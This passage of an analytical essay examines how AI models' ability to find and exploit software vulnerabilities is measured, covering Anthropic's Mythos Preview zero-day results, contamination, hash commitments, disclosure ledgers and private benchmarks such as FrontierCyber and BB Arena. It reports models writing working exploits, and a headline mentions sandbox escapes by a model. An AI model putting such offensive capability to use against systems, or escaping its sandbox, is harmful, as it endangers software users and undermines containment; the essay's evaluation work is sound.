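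The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then worked at once, starting with the highest-rated files, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. Another copy filtered out trivial reports. Human specialists checked the most serious bugs before Anthropic reported them to the maintainers.

The team concentrated on bugs in how programs handle memory. A standard tool detects these reliably, so there is little argument about whether a reported bug is real. The team also chose heavily audited programs, in which reviewers had already found nearly all the easy bugs.

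| Program | Age of the bug | What an attacker could do | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | Crash the program, with little prospect of more | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a file server over the network | Several hours, hundreds of files |

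The FreeBSD result is the most impressive, because the model found the bug and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first prompt. On Linux, the model found bugs that an attacker could trigger over the network but failed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

### The severity ladder and the Firefox test

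These searches had no comparison group, but Anthropic also runs its models on a fixed set of about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier ladder, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program's execution at tier 5. (ExploitBench numbers its tiers the other way round.)

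Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in only one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. Its total for tiers 1 and 2 is two to four times that of each older model, depending on whether Anthropic's counts for those two tiers overlap.

The difference at the top matters more. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, a ten-to-none split in Mythos Preview's favour would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The ten programs were also fully patched, so the model was not exploiting bugs the maintainers had already fixed.

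The most widely quoted comparison used known bugs rather than zero-days. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 148. Anthropic then tested whether models could turn them into exploits. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control in another 29 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says Mythos Preview found the bugs behind the 181 exploits, although Opus 4.6 had found them.

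Memorised write-ups are still an unlikely explanation for the 181 exploits. Mythos Preview's stated training cutoff was no later than 1 January 2026, and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so most public discussion of the bugs probably came too late to be in the training data. However, the 181 are successful attempts, many of which may have used the same bug. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's browser.

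### What the newness of a bug rules out

Even when a model reports a bug that its tester has never heard of, someone else may have found it first. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Of the findings that Anthropic had made public by late August, maintainers had patched 18 before they received Anthropic's report, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

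Such cases weaken Anthropic's argument only if the bug was public before the model's training cutoff. Many of the 18 may have been unknown when the model found them, because Anthropic's findings often wait a long time for human review. Testers should compare the date a bug became public with the training cutoff before they call a discovery new.

A more difficult objection is that a new bug may follow an old pattern. Programmers repeat each other's mistakes, and a model that has read about thousands of them can recognise a similar one. Carlini and colleagues accept this. They credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and point out that most human researchers also rely on known types of vulnerability.

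In a risk assessment, this kind of memory mostly counts as real ability, because a pattern that works on unfamiliar software would also help an attacker. Its effect therefore belongs in p, the success rate on unseen tasks in the first section's formula. The exception is copied code. If two programs contain the same faulty function and the maintainers of one publish a fix, a model that has read the fix needs little skill to find the bug in the other. Outsiders could look for such cases by comparing each published finding with earlier patches.

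Some later results are harder to attribute to remembered patterns. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attacks exploit flaws in the mathematics rather than programming mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the model also invented a new technique during the work.

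Carlini and colleagues also use the zero-days to defend their results on known bugs. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. They doubt that memorization explains this, because the model's exploits for zero-days were just as sophisticated. Their argument is reasonable, but most of the zero-day exploits were still secret when they made it, so readers had to take the comparison on trust.

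### Why there is no natural success rate

A CTF benchmark with 40 challenges has 40 flags to find. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains, so a search that finds three could have found nearly all of them or hardly any. The ten complete takeovers on Anthropic's ladder come to 0.14% of the 7,000 entry points, but most of those entry points may have no bug that serious, so the small percentage doesn't indicate poor performance.

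The results for the data-transfer program curl are hard to interpret. Garrity reports that of Anthropic's five findings there, one was a confirmed vulnerability, three were false alarms, and one was a harmless bug. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, sees no evidence that Mythos Preview finds markedly more than earlier tools did, according to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*. He may be right, but finding only one low-severity vulnerability could also mean that curl had very few left.

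The overlap between two searches can provide a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. Suppose one search finds 40 bugs, an independent search finds 30, and both find 10 of the same bugs. The first search found a third of the second search's bugs. If it also found a third of all the bugs, the total is about 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. In practice, two models tend to find the same easy bugs, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

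Results also depend on how much the tester spends. The OpenBSD run that found the worst bug cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that bug, a thousand runs would find it 63% of the time and a hundred runs only 10% of the time. A tester with a tenth of Anthropic's budget would probably have missed it and might have concluded that the model couldn't find such bugs. The cryptographic attacks cost about $100,000 each.

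The choice of targets matters just as much. The team picked bugs that were easy to verify, in programs whose source code it could read, and described the most interesting ones. Anthropic also says Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere the company looked. A list of zero-days is therefore good evidence that a model can find them, but it doesn't show that the model is better than its predecessor. The severity ladder gives better evidence of improvement because every model had the same targets and the same number of runs.

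Even a fixed set of targets changes as maintainers fix the bugs that models find. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic claims Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding vulnerabilities. If Mythos 5.2 searched the current version of a program that Mythos Preview had already searched, it could find fewer bugs than Mythos Preview did and still be the better model.

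Counts of bugs are also less solid than they look. In April, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, although human reviewers had checked only 198 reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to this extrapolation. (The article also made mistakes of its own. It treated the 7,000 entry points as separate pieces of software and missed the successful Linux exploits.)

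Later reviews partly support Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reports on its web page tracking the findings that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% as real bugs. The firms gave the same severity rating as the model in 88.0% of cases. But the 94.2% includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Maintainers have rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Anthropic attributes the gap to many projects having their own severity rules, which Claude isn't given. That may explain much of the gap, but it also means that "high severity" can't serve as a common unit for scoring models.

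### The conflict between secrecy and safety

A tester who finds a zero-day could keep it secret and use it as a test item. No model could have read about it, and the tester would know that the program contained at least one bug. But the program's users would remain exposed to anyone else who found the bug. If the tester reports it, the maintainers can protect their users, but the patch and advisory become public. Testers can then use the bug to measure exploitation, as ExploitBench and Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym do with known CVEs, but not to measure discovery in a model trained on the advisory.

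Keeping the bug secret may not keep it useful as a test for long either. AISLE's OpenSSL fix and the 18 early patches show that other people often find the same bugs, and this will happen more often as more people search with AI. A tester who kept a stock of secret bugs would put users at risk for a test that was losing its value.

People have to check Anthropic's findings before it reports them, and they can't keep up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported vulnerabilities by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 across 680 projects, out of 37,966 candidates, and maintainers had patched 629. Many of the remaining candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. The rest are about as dangerous as a secret test set would be, although nobody is withholding them to use as a test.

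Testers can report a zero-day immediately and still get some use from it as a test. Maintainers usually have about 90 days to fix the bug before the details are published, and during that time the tester could run other models on the same code. After publication, testers can still use the bug to test discovery by offline models with earlier training cutoffs, though perhaps only for a few months before newer models replace them.

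### Checking secret claims later

Outsiders can't verify a claim about a bug whose details are secret, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of about 15 reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash or, in practice, create a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic releases one of the files, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had exactly that file in April.

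The hash doesn't prove anything about the contents of the files, which Carlini and colleagues admit could be empty. It also doesn't show whether the model found the bug without help or how many searches failed. A deadline is needed too, or a company could keep a false claim sealed forever. Anthropic promised to release each document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the bug. For bugs it had reported by the day of the post, that deadline passed no later than 20 August 2026.

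It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of the April commitments. In May it started a public ledger of its findings, which had 7,349 entries by November. The ledger now includes details of many bugs, including about 95 with public CVE records. The FreeBSD flaw, which Garrity had noticed was missing in June, is among them. But the ledger uses a longer type of hash, so readers can't match its entries to the April hashes directly.

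Some of the descriptions look similar. The April post mentions a bug in a program that runs virtual machines, and the ledger lists one in Firecracker, which is such a program. The post also mentions a flaw that lets attackers bypass certificate checks in a cryptography library. The ledger lists flaws like this in both Botan and wolfSSL, so readers can't tell from the description alone which one is meant. Two of the other April commitments concern a phone's lock screen and a closed-source operating system. The ledger wouldn't include them because it covers only open-source software.

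The ledger is still a better system than the April list. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that each hash covers a description of the bug, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. Anthropic never removes a hash, so the entry for a withdrawn finding stays visible. This makes it harder to commit to many doubtful findings and show only the good ones. But an entry withdrawn before its details are published shows only a hash and a date, so readers can't tell whether it was a false alarm, a duplicate or a report that Anthropic had edited. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

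Outsiders have already used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still sealed after more than 90 days, and pointed out that Anthropic's policy gives conflicting deadlines. In one passage, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is first, but in another it says it will generally wait 45 days after the patch. In August, he found only 202 fixed bugs in the ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his counts.

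Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, mainly because it found that many of the bugs it had reported were duplicates of each other. Anyone who had used the October totals to score the models would have overrated them.

### FrontierCyber

In June 2026, the AI security company Irregular announced *FrontierCyber*, which is meant to make the search for unknown bugs repeatable. Irregular argues that hunting for zero-days in the wild "is not a benchmark", because the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck. *FrontierCyber* instead keeps the target the same and leaves the bug unspecified. This also eases the disclosure conflict, because Irregular can report every bug that a model finds and keep using the target as long as other ways in remain.

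The targets are real phones, routers, databases, online services and software libraries, with their normal defences where possible. Irregular doesn't plant any vulnerabilities or tell the model where to look. For each challenge, it specifies the system, the goal and the starting conditions, including the model's tools and budget. On a phone, for example, the model might start as an app with no special permissions and have to steal a file. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden flag that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

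Because Irregular doesn't know the solution to each challenge, it has to estimate the difficulty. Before testing, it scores each challenge on factors such as the programming language, how thoroughly people have examined the code, how often they have found bugs in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite. For a phone, it starts with the score for the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device and the goal. After the runs, it compares these estimates with what the models achieved.

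The estimates are probably the weakest part of the design. When every model fails a challenge, the models may not be good enough, or the system may have no vulnerability that meets the goal. Correcting the estimates after the runs doesn't fully resolve this uncertainty, because the corrections come from the same models the benchmark is supposed to measure. A comparison between two models on the same targets doesn't depend on the estimates, so it is more trustworthy than a claim that a model has reached the Elite level. Irregular advises against drawing conclusions from any single challenge.

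Planted markers provide evidence of partial progress. A phone's browser, for example, should not have access to the list of other installed apps. To test this, Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser attack, the model has almost certainly got past one of the browser's limits and has probably found an unknown bug, even if it never reaches the goal. If the name doesn't appear, that is much weaker evidence of failure, because a model could get past the limit without looking at the list or mentioning what it saw.

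Irregular also attaches a dated snapshot to every result, recording the challenges, software versions, goals, starting conditions and scoring rules. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same snapshot at about the same time. A June result can't be compared with a September one even on an identical snapshot, because people may have published some of the bugs in between, which would make the later test easier.

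Using the latest software instead may make the test harder for later models, because vendors will have fixed the bugs that earlier models found. As with SCONE-bench, measuring progress over a year would mean rerunning the old models, which will be expensive because the test involves physical phones and long attacks.

Some challenges use old software with known vulnerabilities to test exploitation, and Irregular labels these challenges separately. Current software can also contain publicly reported bugs that nobody has fixed. Reviewers could not tell from the flag that a model had used one of these bugs, so they have to examine how each attack worked.

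Irregular's first results are encouraging but vague. Irregular says that models solved some challenges, made measurable progress on others and found new vulnerabilities, which it is reporting to the vendors. On one phone, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information. Irregular also says that each new generation of models did measurably better, across several developers. But its announcement doesn't name the models or give any scores, and neither does Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. Irregular promised a fuller report covering the challenges, scoring and results.

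Irregular has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need new tests. In a description of its evaluation platform, it says that it already helps "multiple top frontier labs" measure the risks of their systems. It also has an older benchmark, described in *CyScenarioBench*, which it keeps private to avoid contamination. Much of the evidence from other researchers supports Irregular's criticism of public benchmarks, but only Irregular and its partners have seen the results behind its claim that FrontierCyber can separate the best models.

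## Whether private benchmarks stay useful longer

Irregular keeps its older benchmark private to avoid contamination. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no sign among 60 benchmarks that secrecy also delays saturation, even though developers can't train a model on answers they don't have. The paper concludes that hiding test data "does not appear to prevent saturation". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and none of them tests hacking, so the question is still open for hacking benchmarks.

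### How the study measures saturation

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that major AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the reports also had to appear in at least five of them. The researchers then added some benchmarks from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English, bringing the total to 60. The closest of these to hacking are SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work.

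These rules favour public benchmarks. AISI's narrow suite, for example, has no public leaderboard, so it could not have qualified.

The study calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell its best models apart and their scores are close to the highest achievable. To measure this, the researchers compare the best score on the leaderboard with the fifth-best:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

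The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the margin of error. The researchers count 0.7 or more as high saturation, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

That count depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. The researchers treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, so a 500-question test counts as having about 22. They do this to stop a few very large benchmarks from distorting the results. When they used the real number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but most of the others moved only one band and the order of the benchmarks changed little.

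The index also covers only the first half of the definition, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a general test that its designers regularly update to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, but LiveBench's index still puts it among the 29.

Of benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this partly results from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error and therefore the index.

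### What four private benchmarks can show

The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones were of similar age, and their index values did not differ significantly. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as a reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

Four private benchmarks are too few to support much of a conclusion. The best possible result for secrecy would have been that none of the four were highly saturated. Even that would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would include none of the 29 saturated ones about 6% of the time. Comparing index values is more sensitive than comparing counts, but it could still miss a large difference.

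The study also doesn't show whether private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, because the researchers took one snapshot of each leaderboard and did not measure how long the scores took to rise. If a public and a private benchmark are both five years old and both saturated, the public one could still have saturated two years before the private one.

Differences in difficulty and purpose could also hide an effect of secrecy. A designer who wants to rank the strongest models may write very hard tasks and keep them secret, and the benchmark could then last because of its difficulty. A government may keep easier tasks secret because publishing them would help criminals.

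Even if private and public benchmarks saturated equally fast, their scores might not be equally accurate before then. Suppose a private and a public benchmark have equally hard tasks, and exposure turns 24% of failures on the public one into successes. By the formula from the first section, when models' true success rate is 30%, the private score is 30% and the public score is 47%. When the public score reaches 90%, the true rate is already 87%, so if scores are rising by a few points a month, the private benchmark will reach 90% only about a month later. The two would appear to saturate together, although the public one had earlier overstated the models' ability by 17 points.

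Keeping a benchmark private is more likely to make its scores accurate than to keep it useful for longer, because models improve anyway. The best ones now solve nearly all of AISI's longest narrow tasks, which are probably private.

### BB Arena's low scores

The leaderboard results in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* seem to support keeping benchmarks private. BB Arena tests models on 100 private labs, vulnerable websites and web services that its operator built from its own security research. On 25 November 2026, the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of them. By contrast, *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, by the security company Cobalt, reports that Cobalt's agents solved 103 of 104 challenges in a public set of web-hacking tasks. Cobalt adds that the score "doesn't actually matter", because such benchmarks cover only a narrow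 part of what a human tester looks for.

New tasks don't always produce low scores, though. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten labs that the two companies designed around real vulnerabilities. Three models from 2025, all older than Opus 5, solved nine of the ten between them, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. The agents did worse with a broader, more realistic task and less direction. BB Arena's agents also get little direction, with no source code or hints, which may partly explain their low scores.

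BB Arena also grades strictly. Each lab has four stages, from the first break-in to the end of the attack, and a model gets credit for the lab only if it proves it completed all four. For each stage, the lab's checking program must have detected the action, and the record of the run must contain a proof specific to that copy of the lab. This should exclude most of the shortcuts that inflated scores on Cybench and CVE-Bench.

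Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 rungs, 88 in the 22 labs it solved and 90 in labs it did not finish. An unfinished lab can contribute at most three rungs, so the model made progress in at least 30 more labs. If BB Arena had given full credit for the first rung, Opus 5 would have scored at least 52 instead of 22.

The models may also have run out of time. Fourteen of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23.6 and 25.6 minutes per lab, although the fastest of the 14 generates text more than five times as quickly as the slowest. This suggests that a time limit ended many of the runs. ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, a security company's account of its own tests, warns that a failed run may reflect the budget or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. Every solve rate is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's ability. BB Arena allows one retry, which raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's total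 from 17 solved labs to 21.

Some models may have scored badly because they stopped early. GPT-6 Sol solved 5 labs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. GPT-6 Sol spent about six minutes per lab, much less than most of the other models averaged.

The top score of 22 labs is also not necessarily the best that any current model could do. BB Arena left 11 of its 31 configurations unranked because the models refused to continue in more than ten labs, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Mythos Preview appears in the ranking. The top three ranked models solved 22, 21 and 21 labs, which is effectively a tie. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives the top five a saturation index of 0.70, at the threshold for high saturation, although the best of them failed 78 labs. If the formula used the number of labs instead of its square root, the index would drop to 0.03.

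BB Arena's operator says that models can't have trained on the benchmark's labs. This is plausible for a first test, but harder to guarantee for later ones. BB Arena reports an "API success" rate for every ranked model, which implies that the models were tested through online services. The companies that run those services would have received records of the attacks, as happens when CAISI tests closed models. The operator also advertises "Black-box labs for AI training". Even if those are different labs, a developer who bought them would be training models on tasks by the same designers.

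### Public and private benchmarks compared

| | Public benchmark | Private benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to training | High once tasks or write-ups are online | Lower for original tasks, but testing can leak them, and tasks based on CVEs share public material |
| Exposure to lookup | High if the agent has web access | No published solution to find, but agents may find exposed flags or public advisories |
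| Outside checking of errors | Anyone can inspect the tasks and scoring | Only people whom the operator admits can inspect them |
| Repeatability | Anyone with enough money can rerun the test | Usually only the operator can rerun it |
| Comparison across laboratories | Every developer can run it, but often with different harnesses and budgets | Consistent if one operator tests every model under the same conditions |
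| Cost of renewal | Lower if new attacks or competitions supply tasks | High if specialists must write original tasks |
| Conflicts of interest | Common, but outsiders can check the results | Common, and outsiders must trust the operator |

The main advantage of publishing a benchmark is that outsiders can check it. OpenZeppelin could dispute four of EVMbench's vulnerabilities because it could read the list, and anyone can inspect the scoring rules that CVE-Bench's developers had to correct. Public results also allow new analyses. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published a grid of eight models' results on each of Cybench's 40 tasks, so readers can see whether two models with similar totals solved the same challenges.

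If one of BB Arena's checking programs wrongly rejected a valid attack, outsiders would have no easy way to find out, because the lab would just look difficult. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found many tests that rejected correct answers, so such errors are a realistic concern for any benchmark with strict grading.

A public benchmark can still be expensive to repeat. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, 122 ExploitBench runs with Mythos Preview cost about $36,428, while 123 runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $3,075. A full run of BB Arena cost $923 with Opus 5 and $33.42 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved only one fewer lab than Opus 5. Outsiders could easily afford to repeat BB Arena's tests, but they don't have the labs.

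A single operator can still make its own results more reliable. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* describes a test in which every model attempts the same challenges ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the target. This makes the scores more precise and the comparison between developers fairer. But repeating a challenge can't reveal a fault that affects all ten attempts.

The effort needed to renew a benchmark depends mainly on where its tasks come from. Irregular took six months to build the first version of FrontierCyber, according to Help Net Security. Peng, Wu and Zhou, by contrast, collected 22 new smart-contract attacks from about three weeks of public incidents. Original tasks take a lot of work to create, which also tends to keep private benchmarks small. Small benchmarks give less precise scores, so they may stop distinguishing between the best models while those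 models still fail many tasks.

Public and private benchmarks can both create conflicts of interest. A low score on BB Arena could encourage a developer to buy training labs from BB Arena's operator. Bugcrowd sells hundreds of thousands of training environments based on real open-source vulnerabilities, and says leading AI developers already use them (Bugcrowd, 2026). It also launched ExploitBench with experts from Carnegie Mellon University, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026). ExploitBench's bugs are in V8, which is also open-source, so Bugcrowd would have to keep them out of its training environments to prevent customers from practising on the test.

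The developers under test also helped pay for ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied credits for running their models. Because ExploitBench is public, a sceptic with enough money can test GPT-5.5 again.

An outside organisation can reduce these conflicts by running tests that several companies contribute. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, launched an index of this kind in September 2026. It combines three "partner-contributed and open benchmarks" that measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. The launch partners are Collinear AI, IBM, Nvidia and Vercel. IBM and Nvidia also develop AI models, so the choice of benchmarks could still favour the partners, even if Artificial Analysis runs the benchmarks the same way for every model.

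### Public samples with a hidden remainder

Operators can keep some of the advantages of both public and private benchmarks by publishing only part of a benchmark. Arena, a separate site from BB Arena, does this for its general ranking of chatbots. It publishes a fraction of its data and all the code that calculates the ranking, and says that this allows anyone to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the calculation, but not the data that Arena withholds.

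Developers can also use the public part of a benchmark as training material for the hidden part. Critics claimed that a developer could achieve a 112% gain in Chatbot Arena (now Arena) by training on its data. Arena replied that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, and so did not represent the live ranking. That is a good reason to doubt the 112% figure for Arena itself, but training on released questions could still give a smaller benefit on similar hidden ones.

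CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has both public and private tasks, but CAISI doesn't report separate scores for them. Separate scores would be most useful if the public tasks were a random sample of the full set. The two parts would then be equally difficult apart from chance, so a model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have benefited from exposure to them. Models trained before the public tasks were published could serve as a check, since they should do about equally well on both parts.

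Detecting a small gap between a model's scores on published and private tasks would need a large benchmark. If BB Arena published a random 50 of its 100 labs and a new model solved about 22% of the private ones, the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 23 percentage points or more. With 500 labs in each group, it would reliably detect a gap of about seven points.

### Delayed release

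An operator can also keep tasks secret while they are in use and publish them afterwards. Tang and colleagues plan to do this with the challenges from their campus competition. Other researchers can then check the challenges for faults and repeat the runs.

Readers also need to know that the released tasks are the ones the operator used. The operator could prove this by publishing a hash of every task and scoring program at the start, and the files themselves when it retires the benchmark. Anthropic uses hashes in this way for its undisclosed vulnerabilities.

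If the benchmark is already saturated, the operator loses little by publishing it. The main drawback is that the designers can no longer safely reuse their ideas in the next version, because models may learn the techniques from the old one. Waiting until saturation to publish also means that people would discover errors only after relying on the scores, perhaps for years.

### Access for independent auditors

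Independent auditors could find errors sooner without making the tasks public. Security firms already review Anthropic's secret bug reports, and auditors could examine hidden benchmark tasks in much the same way. They could attempt a sample of the tasks, try valid attacks that the designers had not intended, and read records of both successful and failed runs.

An auditor would have to check a fairly large sample. If eight of BB Arena's 100 labs were faulty, an auditor who checked a random 30 would still miss all eight about 5% of the time. If 25 were faulty, an auditor who checked only ten at random would miss all 25 about as often.

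Auditors could also leak the tasks. Few people outside the security industry can check a difficult hacking task, and many who can are employed by companies that sell training labs or AI testing. An operator would therefore need to forbid auditors from reusing the tasks and should tell readers who the auditors work for.
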